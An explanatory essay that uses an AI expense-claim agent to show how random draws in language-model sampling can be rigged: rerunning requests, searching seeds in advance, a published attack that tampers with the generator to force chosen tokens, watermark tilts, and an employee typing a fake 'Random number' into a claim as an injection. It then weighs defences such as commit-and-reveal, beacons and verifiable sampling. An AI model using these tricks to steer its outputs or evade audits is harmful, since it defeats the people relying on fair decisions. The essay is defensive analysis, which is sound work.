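| "Inspect" (probability 0.2) | 20% | 49% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
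| An outcome with probability 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

On average, the manager needs five runs to get an inspection, or 1.25 runs to get an approval if she wants to spare a friend.

Employees can do the same if the expense website tells them at once that the agent has picked their claim for inspection and still lets them withdraw it. An employee can file a false claim, withdraw it if the agent picks it, and file it again until the agent doesn't pick it. They never pay the 500-euro penalty, so every false claim earns them 100 euros.

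Selection can also happen by accident. Many programs repeat a request when the answer has the wrong format. If "inspect" answers come with a longer explanation and half of them fail the format check, while every "approve" answer passes, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Programs also commonly run the model several times and take the majority answer, which makes sense for a maths problem. With five runs per claim, the expense agent would inspect a claim only if at least three runs ended in "inspect", which would happen for about 6% of claims.

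### Trying seeds in advance

If the manager can send a seed with her request, she can look beforehand for one that gives the decisions she wants. Suppose three claims are waiting, the first two from friends and the third from the employee who complained, and the server takes the draws for all three from one stream. With the toy generator, seed 15 gives the draws 0.875, 0.5625 and 0, so the agent approves the first two claims and inspects the third. Of the other fifteen seeds, only seed 4 leads to the same decisions.

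If the agent answers with a single token, the manager doesn't need to run the model for this search. She knows that the model gives "inspect" a probability of 0.2, so she only has to compute the random draws for each seed. She has to try about $k$ seeds to find a pattern of decisions with probability $1/k$, and a 32-bit seed has 4.3 billion possible values. The chance that a given seed makes the agent approve 99 particular claims in a row is $0.8^{99}$, or about 1 in 4 billion, so at least one seed probably does this.

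If the agent reasons before it decides, she has to run the model for each seed she tries, but ten runs still give her an 89% chance of a single inspection. With a host that doesn't accept seeds, such as Anthropic, she can only rerun the request.

### What the records reveal

A careful company might record the model, the input, the settings, the seed and the decision for every claim, so that an auditor can replay it. The manager's chosen run passes this test, because the seed is valid and the model did give the recorded answer. The replay proves that the seed leads to the decision, but not that the manager tried only one seed. The same is true of a system like EigenAI, where the sender of a request specifies the seed.

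The answer doesn't reveal the selection either. When Mächtle and colleagues hid messages in llama.cpp's seeds, the sender chose the seed before generating the text, and the text showed no statistical trace of the choice. They assumed that the sender encrypts the message, which makes the chosen seeds as evenly spread as random ones. The manager picks seeds for their outcomes, so her seeds are less evenly spread, and over many claims this changes how often each outcome occurs.

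The change is hard to notice if she interferes only occasionally. Suppose 50 employees file 20 claims each, and she makes sure that the agent never inspects her friend's claims. The expected number of inspections falls from 200 to 196, while chance alone moves the total by about 13 either way. An auditor might instead look for employees whose claims all escaped inspection. For any one employee, this happens by chance only 1.2% of the time, but the probability that it happens to at least one of 50 employees is 44%. It is good evidence only if the auditor had a reason to suspect the friend before looking at the numbers.

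A record of attempts is more useful than a record of decisions. If the host logs every request, ten requests for one claim stand out, and the company's bill includes all ten. The manager must not be able to edit this log. If she tries seeds on her own computer and then sends only one request, even a complete log misses the earlier attempts. The auditor then has to ask where the seed came from, and the company can answer only if it committed to the seed before the manager could see the claims.

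Many encryption programs use elliptic curves from NIST, the US standards agency. Critics suspected that someone had picked the seeds behind these curves to make the encryption weak. As Schneier relays in *Entries Tagged "random numbers"*, Jerry Solinas had derived the seeds from a string of text. Solinas tried to reconstruct them so that NIST could show they were harmless, but he had forgotten the string.

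Machine-learning researchers call a version of this problem seed hacking. Training a model also uses random numbers, so a researcher can train it with many seeds and report only the best results. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates this with runs of a single training method, so any apparent improvement over that method must be false. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures the effect on AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Reporting the best of 10 seeds adds 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 adds 0.026. The researcher gains little because all the seeds give similar scores, unlike the manager's seeds, which differ in the outcome she cares about.

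### Tampering with the generator

Someone who controls the generator can choose the outcome without discarding any runs. In a May 2026 preprint, You and colleagues demonstrated this by tampering with the software that supplies the random numbers, so that the draws led to tokens they had chosen in advance. The model's probabilities stayed the same.

Their largest test used GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. A trial succeeded only if the model produced every token of a target sequence. They succeeded in 538 of 540 trials, over nine combinations of temperature and top-p. The two failures involved tokens with a probability below one in ten million, which is too small for the number format they used. They also tested four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and all 180 trials with each model succeeded. Developers had further trained these newer models to follow instructions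 or to reason, but such training offers no protection because it changes only the probabilities.

The attacker needs access to the serving program's memory and to the probabilities it has just computed. You et al. consider an attacker who slips altered code into a software package that the host installs. Anyone with this much access could tamper more directly, for example by changing "inspect" to "approve" in the finished answer.

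You et al. argue that their method is harder to detect because it leaves the weights, the input and the probabilities unchanged. This is true if monitoring checks only those three things. But an auditor who replayed the run with the recorded seed and an untampered generator would get different tokens. An auditor could also compare the chosen tokens with their probabilities, and a text full of one-in-a-million tokens would look suspicious. The second check wouldn't help with the expense agent, because "approve" has a probability of 0.8 and wouldn't look unusual.

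The paper acknowledges that the attack can't be carried out remotely and wasn't tested on any model above 7 billion parameters. As a defence, it proposes taking the draws from a quantum device, hardware that measures unpredictable physical noise. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with the ordinary generator and failed in all 100 with the quantum device. The paper also notes that this defence relies on a stored supply of numbers, which needs refilling.

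The defence is less secure than these results suggest. You et al. reject cryptographic generators because an attacker inside the software could replace one, but the same attacker could replace the code that reads numbers from the quantum device. The stored supply was also a file of 50 million numbers on a disk, so anyone who copied it could predict the draws.

### Watermarks that compute the draw from a key

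Whoever sets a text watermark's key controls the draw. Anthropic traces its own method to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's scheme works like the exponential trick, but a formula computes the random-looking numbers from a secret key and the few words before the choice. As *MirrorMark* (2026) notes, the same prompt and key therefore always produce the same token. This stops the manager from getting a different answer by rerunning the request, but it lets anyone who has the key, the model and the input replay every choice.

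The key works like a permanent seed. If it leaks, it exposes every choice the host makes until the host changes it, not just one stream of draws as a leaked seed would. The host could also try several keys before choosing one, as the manager does with seeds.

Recognizing a watermarked text takes less information than replaying it, because the detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. It recomputes the numbers for the tokens in the text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

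Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The players notice no difference, but a player who knew the starting digit could predict every roll. Anthropic could predict its models' random choices in the same way.

### How SynthID-Text shifts a choice

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how it works. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a mark of 0 or 1. It then holds a tournament between candidates drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A candidate with mark 1 beats one with mark 0, and ties are broken at random.

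Suppose the expense agent's tournament has a single round with two candidates. If only "inspect" has mark 1, the agent inspects whenever at least one candidate is "inspect", which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If only "approve" has mark 1, the agent inspects only when both candidates are "inspect", which happens with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

| Marks | How often the key assigns them | Probability of inspection |
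|---|---|---|
| Both tokens have the same mark | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Only "inspect" has mark 1 | 1/4 | 0.36 |
| Only "approve" has mark 1 | 1/4 | 0.04 |

The average is still 0.2. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) states the general rule that the tournament leaves the probabilities unchanged on average over many keys but changes them for any particular key and context. A host uses one key, so if the words before the decision are always the same, the same row of the table applies to the agent every time.

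The real scheme has many rounds, each with new marks. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives the default as 30. Each round in which the marks differ shifts the probability up or down, and after many such rounds it is usually close to 0 or 1. After 30 rounds, someone with the key and the model's probabilities could guess the expense agent's choice correctly at least 97% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who always guesses "approve". Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many rounds it uses.

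### Repeated contexts

If the expense agent writes the same words before every decision, Aaronson's scheme has the same effect as a fixed seed. SynthID-Text leaves a little randomness in each decision but biases them all in the same direction, and a few approved claims are enough to suggest that direction to the employee.

Designers handle repetition with repeated-context masking. The software applies the watermark the first time a given series of tokens comes before a choice, and samples normally when that series occurs again. Fewer tokens then carry the watermark, which weakens it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* turns masking off in its experiments to get a stronger signal.

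How much masking helps depends on how long the software keeps its record of past contexts. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem from the SynthID-Text paper that if the record covers $K$ responses, the watermark doesn't distort the model's probabilities over those $K$ responses. That paper's own system uses $K = 1$, so it clears the record after each response. This protects a long essay that repeats a phrase, but not the expense agent, which answers each claim in a separate response, so "Decision:" would count as new every time.

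### Evidence from Claude

Desyatirikov's experiments suggest that the watermark on Anthropic's Claude models repeats its tilt from one response to the next. In September 2026, he asked Claude Fable 5.1 thousands of times to write a short sentence that contained a 40-digit number and ended with plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The sentence had ten possible openings, and the number had nine versions, which differed only in the last digit. If the random draws were fresh each time and the model had no preference linked to the digit, the last digit shouldn't affect the fruit. But the average share of Fable's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits. For two Claude models that had no watermark at the time, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

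This comparison alone is weak evidence. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than for others, so the test was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. He also found that Qwen3-8B, an open model he ran without a watermark, varied by 59 points, apparently because it associates certain digits with certain fruits.

A second round of tests in November was more informative because Anthropic had by then listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points with no refusals, and its preferences for each digit closely resembled Fable's. Two newer watermarked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed a similar pattern, as expected if all four models share a key. Haiku 4.5 didn't show this shift, and Desyatirikov can't explain why. He considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible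 explanation for the other models' results, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that the texts carry one.

The watermark may also affect short answers, including those of an agent that answers in one word. Anthropic says that it applies to all generated text, although The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* says that texts of more than 200 tokens carry it. Desyatirikov's sentences were far shorter than that, so if the watermark caused the shift, it affects short answers too.

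An operator can reduce the problem by having the agent write the claim number immediately before its decision. Each decision then has a different context, so the watermark no longer tilts them all the same way. Staff without the key can't work out which way it will tilt the next decision, though Anthropic still could. The same article reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, so operators who switch to another large host may face the same question about its watermark.

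## Random numbers that no single party controls

Most remedies for predictable choices keep outsiders from predicting the draw, but the host can still read or replace it. The same is true of the claim number that hides a watermark's tilt from staff. Preventing that requires a number that several parties help generate, or one that comes from outside the company.

### Fresh randomness from the operating system

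An operator who only worries about outsiders can use the operating system's random numbers. Linux seeds them with small unpredictable details of key presses, mouse movements and disk activity, according to *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026). A program can take a 256-bit seed from this source and use a cryptographic generator to expand it into a stream of numbers. Staff can't try every seed, and nobody knows a shortcut. Each request takes new numbers from the stream, so twenty copies of a false taxi claim get twenty independent decisions, as long as the system doesn't reuse a cached response.

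The seed and the generator both have to be strong. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), a paper on recovering the seeds of image generators, describes a PyTorch extension for cryptographic random numbers. One mode uses the operating system's randomness and doesn't let the user set a seed. The other lets the user set a seed and encrypts the output of a Mersenne Twister, but the seed has only 32 bits, so this mode is still weak. The paper recommends a generator such as ChaCha20 with a 256-bit seed, which keeps runs repeatable.

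None of this stops the host's administrator from logging every number before the model's software uses it, or from swapping the generator for one whose output she knows. The manager can still rerun a claim until she gets an answer she likes. If nobody saves the seed, an auditor can't replay the decision.

### Hardware and quantum sources

A physical device changes whom the company has to trust. The device that You and colleagues propose measures quantum fluctuations of light and produces 600 million random bits per second. They argue that an attacker would have to compromise the device or its driver, which is harder than altering a software library. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who controls one library, but it doesn't apply to the host, who installs the driver and can read the numbers as they arrive.

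Every attack on the protected sampler failed, but this is weak evidence for quantum randomness in particular. The attack alters the ordinary generator, which that sampler no longer used, so any source the attacker hadn't reached would presumably have worked as well. You et al. also suggest running statistical tests on the numbers continuously. These tests can catch a broken device, but they can't detect whether someone has copied its stored numbers.

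The protection added 0.6% to the median time per token. The 95th-percentile time rose by 59% because the program sometimes had to wait for stored numbers.

Yeoh and colleagues at JPMorganChase propose a way to use a quantum computer without trusting its owner. A client sends the owner randomly chosen quantum circuits, and the owner runs them and returns the results by a deadline. Some results are much more likely than others, and a quantum computer produces the likely ones more often than guessing would. The client scores the results on a scale where guessing averages about 0 and an ideal quantum computer about 1. An ordinary computer could also score well by simulating the circuits, but not before the deadline, provided that an unproven assumption about the difficulty of simulation holds.

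So that outsiders can check the result, the circuits come from the latest block of a public blockchain, and the owner has to post the answer there by a deadline. The verifier uses the first answer posted after a set moment, so nobody can run the procedure several times and keep the result they like best. Checking the answers takes a lot of computing, and a company that inspects taxi receipts has simpler options.

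### Giving the model a random number

The model can also get a random number from a tool. Suppose the company gives the expense agent a tool that returns a random whole number from 1 to 5, and tells the agent to inspect a claim if the number is 1. The agent writes a request, the software runs the tool and adds the result, say 4, to the text, and the agent continues. If it follows its instructions, "approve" now has a probability close to 1. This works even at temperature zero, because the randomness is in the input and the model only has to apply a rule to it. The inspection rate also no longer depends on whether the model gives "inspect" a probability of exactly 0.2.

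The tool can have the same faults as a sampler. If the agent writes its own Python code to get a number, the code may set the seed to 42, as many programming examples do, and every claim then gets the same draw. The agent may also call the tool a second time and use the later number. Leaving the draw to an ordinary program is safer. The agent then only decides how likely an inspection should be, perhaps 0.1 for the sandwich and 0.6 for the helicopter ride, and the program draws a number and compares it with that probability.

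Without a tool, the agent could compute its choice from details of the claim. For example, it could inspect a claim if the digits of the amount add up to a multiple of 5. That gives roughly the right rate, and the choices look haphazard, but anyone who knows the rule can predict them. An employee who knows it can avoid inspection by claiming 60.41 euros instead of 60.40, whose digits add up to 10.

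Including a claim number in the prompt prevents an exact-match cache from reusing an earlier claim's response, but at temperature zero the agent still approves every claim, because the number doesn't provide a random draw.

### Why the model can't check whether a number is fresh

The text "Random number: 4" is the same whether the 4 came from a die, a fixed list, a cache or the manager, so the model computes the same probabilities in each case and cannot distinguish the sources. A stateless call also contains no earlier numbers to compare the 4 with. Even a thousand numbers wouldn't help, because numbers generated from a seed the manager has could also look random.

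The agent could ask a second tool to verify the number, but the answer would again be text from someone else's software. An employee can exploit this by typing "Random number: 4" into a claim's description, which the agent may mistake for the tool's result. Anyone who wants to know whether a number was fresh has to check outside the model, with software they control.

### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

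In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked how two people who distrust each other could toss a coin by telephone. If one of them tosses it and reports the result, the other has no reason to believe the report. Blum's solution was for one person to commit to a secret before the other makes a choice. The company and its employee can use the same idea, now called commit-and-reveal:

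1. When the employee opens a new claim form, the operator picks a secret number $a$ from 0 to 4 at random. It pads $a$ with 256 random bits and publishes a hash of the result, labelled with the claim number.
2. The employee files the claim together with a number $b$ from 0 to 4.
3. The operator reveals $a$ and the random bits. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.
4. The agent inspects the claim if $a + b$ is divisible by 5.

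If $a$ is 3 and the employee sends 4, the sum is 7 and the agent approves the claim. If the employee sends 2 instead, the sum is 5 and the agent inspects the claim.

The padding matters because $a$ has only five possible values. If the operator hashed $a$ alone, the employee could hash the numbers 0 to 4 and see which one matched. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for groups that evaluate language models together, similarly has each evaluator commit to a score with a random value mixed in, which keeps the others from copying the score.

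The inspection rate is right if either the operator or the employee is honest. For any $b$ the employee sends, exactly one of the five values of $a$ leads to an inspection, so the chance is 1/5 if the operator picked $a$ at random and kept it secret. Likewise, for any $a$ the operator committed to, exactly one $b$ leads to an inspection, so the chance is also 1/5 if the employee picks $b$ at random. An employee who distrusts the manager can therefore pick $b$ by rolling a die, rerolling any six, and know that the manager had no influence over the draw.

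The manager and her friend can still cheat if she tells the friend that $a$ is 3 and the friend then avoids sending 2. To prevent this, the company can have an auditor commit to a third number $c$ and use $a + b + c$ for the draw. The draw is then fair unless all three collude.

The commitment has to come before the employee's choice. If the operator could pick $a$ after seeing $b$, the manager could answer a 2 with a 3 to get an inspection, or with any other number to avoid one. If the operator instead announced $a$ openly at the start, the employee could choose $b$ to avoid an inspection. The hash prevents both, because the employee can't work out $a$ from it and the operator can't find a different $a$ and padding that produce the same hash. The claim must also be final once the employee sends $b$. Otherwise the employee could learn that an inspection was coming and correct the amount.

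The method works for other probabilities too. If $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the agent can inspect a claim with probability 0.37 by inspecting it only if the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 100 is below 37. If the agent sets the probability itself, the employee should file the claim first and send $b$ only after that probability is on record. Otherwise, the manager could work out the sum and adjust the probability to get the result she wants.

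### When someone refuses to reveal

As soon as $b$ arrives, the operator knows the result, but the employee doesn't yet. A manager who dislikes the result can say that the server crashed and ask the employee to start again. If the company allows such restarts, she gets an inspection after five attempts on average, just as she would by rerunning the model.

No fixed outcome for a missing reveal works against both of her motives. If a missing reveal leads to an inspection, she can have the employee who complained inspected every time by never revealing. If it leads to an approval, she can protect her friend by refusing to reveal whenever the sum is divisible by 5. The company needs a penalty that doesn't depend on the draw, such as investigating anyone who fails to reveal.

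A known problem with combining secrets from many participants is that the last one to reveal can calculate the result first and refuse to reveal if it is unfavourable. In *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), a design for generating random numbers on a blockchain, each participant hashes a secret, hashes the result again and publishes the second hash. Once everyone has done this, they reveal the first hashes, and the system combines these to set the order in which the secrets must be revealed, so nobody can plan on being last. The last participant can still refuse, so *Commit-Reveal²* also requires a deposit from everyone, which has to be worth more than a favourable result.

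### Verifiable random functions

An operator with thousands of claims may not want to publish a new commitment for each. A verifiable random function replaces these commitments with one secret key and its matching public key. For any input, such as claim number 347, the operator uses the secret key to compute an output that looks random and a proof that the output is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, but without the secret key they can't compute the output beforehand. The agent inspects a claim if the claim's output, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below 0.2. Online lotteries use these functions, and some blockchains use them to choose who adds the next block.

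The operator can't invent a different output for claim 347, but it can foresee the output because the keys fix the results for all claim numbers in advance. Yeoh and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the key holder colludes with whoever picks the input. Here, the manager could give her friend a list of claim numbers that will escape inspection. They also warn that anyone who can influence the input and see the outputs may try many inputs and submit the best one. If the manager assigns the claim numbers, she can do this alone. She could also generate several pairs of keys and publish the pair whose results she prefers.

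To prevent all of this, the input can include a value that didn't exist when the employee filed the claim.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes such values on a fixed schedule. NIST runs one, and a group of organizations called the League of Entropy jointly runs another, drand. One of drand's networks publishes a new value every three seconds. Its members sign each round together, and the random value is a hash of their combined signature. Each round has only one valid signature, so nobody can choose between several. Nobody can compute it early unless at least a set number of members collude.

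A beacon doesn't need the company's cooperation, so a manager who dislikes the result can't stop it from appearing. But the value is public, so even if it was unpredictable a few seconds earlier, it is useless against someone who can see it before acting. Suppose the company hashes the text of each claim together with the latest beacon value and uses the result to choose a fifth of the claims for inspection. The employee can read the value, calculate before filing whether the claim would be inspected, and make small changes, such as adding a comma, until it wouldn't be. This takes 1.25 versions on average, including the original.

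The rule therefore has to name one specific round that comes after the employee has filed. As *Seal, Then Sample* notes, a party that may choose which past round to use can search for a favourable one. The drand network produces 28,800 rounds a day, and the manager would need to try only about five to find one that triggers an inspection.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol that incorporates these rules. It lets outsiders check a random sample of otherwise private data, such as the questions in a test for AI models. The owner publishes a hash of each item, and a later drand value determines which items the owner must reveal. In one mode, the software combines the drand value with each item's hash to produce a number, and selects the item if that number is below a threshold. With a threshold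 of 1/5, this is the same as the expense agent's draw.

Because the owner could claim to have committed earlier than it did, several independent servers record when the commitment arrives. The owner signs the number of the current round, and the sample comes from the value two rounds later. A server must reject a commitment that reaches it less than a second before that value is due, and may not substitute a later round. In tests with three servers, every accepted commitment used the intended round. Without the signed round number, servers that received the commitment at different times often disagreed about which round to use.

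Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how much hidden retries would help a cheating owner. If 10 items in a list of 1,000 are bad and the beacon selects 10% of the list, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.35. The probability rises to 0.88 if the owner secretly registers five versions of the list and shows only the one with the most favorable sample. To prevent this, each NoCherry server accepts only one commitment under an agreed name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what the owner registered, so the owner can't secretly abandon an unfavorable sample. If the owner doesn't reveal a selected item, the audit fails.

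The company could commit to each day's list of claims in this way. The protocol would show that the beacon had picked the inspections fairly from the list, but not that the list was complete. A manager could still keep a friend's claim out of the draw by leaving it off the list.

### Letting auditors replay a decision nobody could foresee

The company may want the model itself to make the random choice, with a seed that lets auditors repeat it. It can do this by committing to the seed, acting, and revealing the seed later. On the first of the month, the host picks a 256-bit master seed $s$ at random and publishes its hash. For claim number $n$, it then uses the seed

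$$\text{seed}_n = \text{Hash}(s, n, R_n)$$

where $R_n$ is the first beacon value published after an outside server has recorded the claim. At the end of the month, the host reveals $s$. The auditor checks it against the published hash, looks up the old beacon values, recalculates the seeds and replays the decisions.

The employee can't predict a decision because $s$ is secret until the end of the month, and the host can't because $R_n$ doesn't exist until the claim is final. Without the beacon value, the host could compute every seed on the first day, or try many master seeds before publishing a hash. If an employee disputes a decision mid-month, the host can reveal that claim's seed to the auditor without exposing the others, because nobody can compute $s$ from it. The auditor can't check that the seed was the right one until $s$ is revealed.

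The output depends on more than the seed. If the manager can still edit the agent's instructions after $R_n$ appears, she can try slightly different wordings on the claim until one gives the decision she wants, and the auditor's replay will confirm it. The host therefore has to commit to the model, the instructions and the settings along with the seed. It also needs a reliable record of the claim and of what any tools returned.

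Rounding may make a few replays disagree with the original. When the agent answers in one word and the model runs on Nvidia hardware of a similar type, the auditor can check how close the draw was to the boundary. A draw of 0.2003 might fall on either side, but rounding can't explain an "inspect" with a draw of 0.7. When the agent also writes out its reasoning, the auditor has more evidence. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a wrong seed from 100 to 500 tokens.

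Their method requires the model's weights, a host that accepts a seed with each request, and the exact procedure that turns the seed into random numbers. They recommend that hosts of open models agree on a standard procedure, which is usually only a few dozen lines of code. For a closed model, the host would have to run the replay itself or give an auditor access.

The table compares the remedies when both an employee and the host might cheat. The last row assumes the host has also committed to the model, instructions and settings.

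| Source of the draw | Can the employee foresee it? | Can the host foresee it? | Can the host choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and cryptographic generator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum device on the host's server | No | Yes, once it has stored the numbers | Yes |
| Commit-and-reveal | No | Only once $b$ arrives | Only by refusing to reveal |
| Verifiable random function of the claim number | No | Yes | Only through the keys or the claim number |
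| Beacon value published after filing | No | No | No |
| Committed seed combined with a later beacon value | No | Only once the beacon value appears | Only by refusing to run the claim or reveal the seed |

### Proposals for language models

Several recent systems for language models use commitments, mostly for purposes other than the model's own random choices. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a system in which models that judge other models' answers commit to their scores before learning which model wrote each answer. The system uses a ledger compatible with the Ethereum blockchain. Other systems use randomness to decide which parts of a model's work to check.

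*VeriLLM* (2025) has each computer in a network commit to its intermediate results, then hashes all the commitments together to decide which results to check. The paper argues that nobody can predict the selection when they commit. That claim seems too strong for the last computer to commit, which could read the other commitments and try several versions of its own before posting one.

*Seal, Then Sample* measured a search of this kind. The system divides a model's calculation into chunks, has the host commit to the values that pass between them, and then proves that a random selection of chunks is correct. If the selection depends only on the commitment, a cheating host can keep changing the commitment until the selection misses the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with the small model GPT-2, and the host needed three attempts on average when 10 of 25 chunks were checked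 and two were false. If the selection instead depends on an outside challenge that arrives after the commitment, the host gets only one attempt, which succeeds about a third of the time.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) comes closer to protecting the model's own draws. The host commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and a secret sampling key. For each request, the customer sends a fresh random number and the host adds one of its own. The software derives the draws from the key and these two numbers. It picks a group of 32 tokens with the exponential trick and then one token from the group with inverse-transform sampling. The host later proves that its tokens follow this rule, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the key or the weights.

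The customer contributes to the draw, but the host picks its own number last. The host can therefore try many numbers and keep the one that leads to the answer it wants. Song acknowledges this and explicitly excludes it from the system's guarantees. The host could instead commit to its number before the customer sends theirs, as the operator does with $a$, but it could still refuse to answer.

A second limitation, which matters more for the expense agent, is that the default settings tolerate violations in just under half of the tokens, because the system is designed to catch hosts that save money by running a cheaper model. If the agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and the host changes only the final "inspect" to "approve", the proof can still pass. Proofs are also slow to generate. One took about 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.
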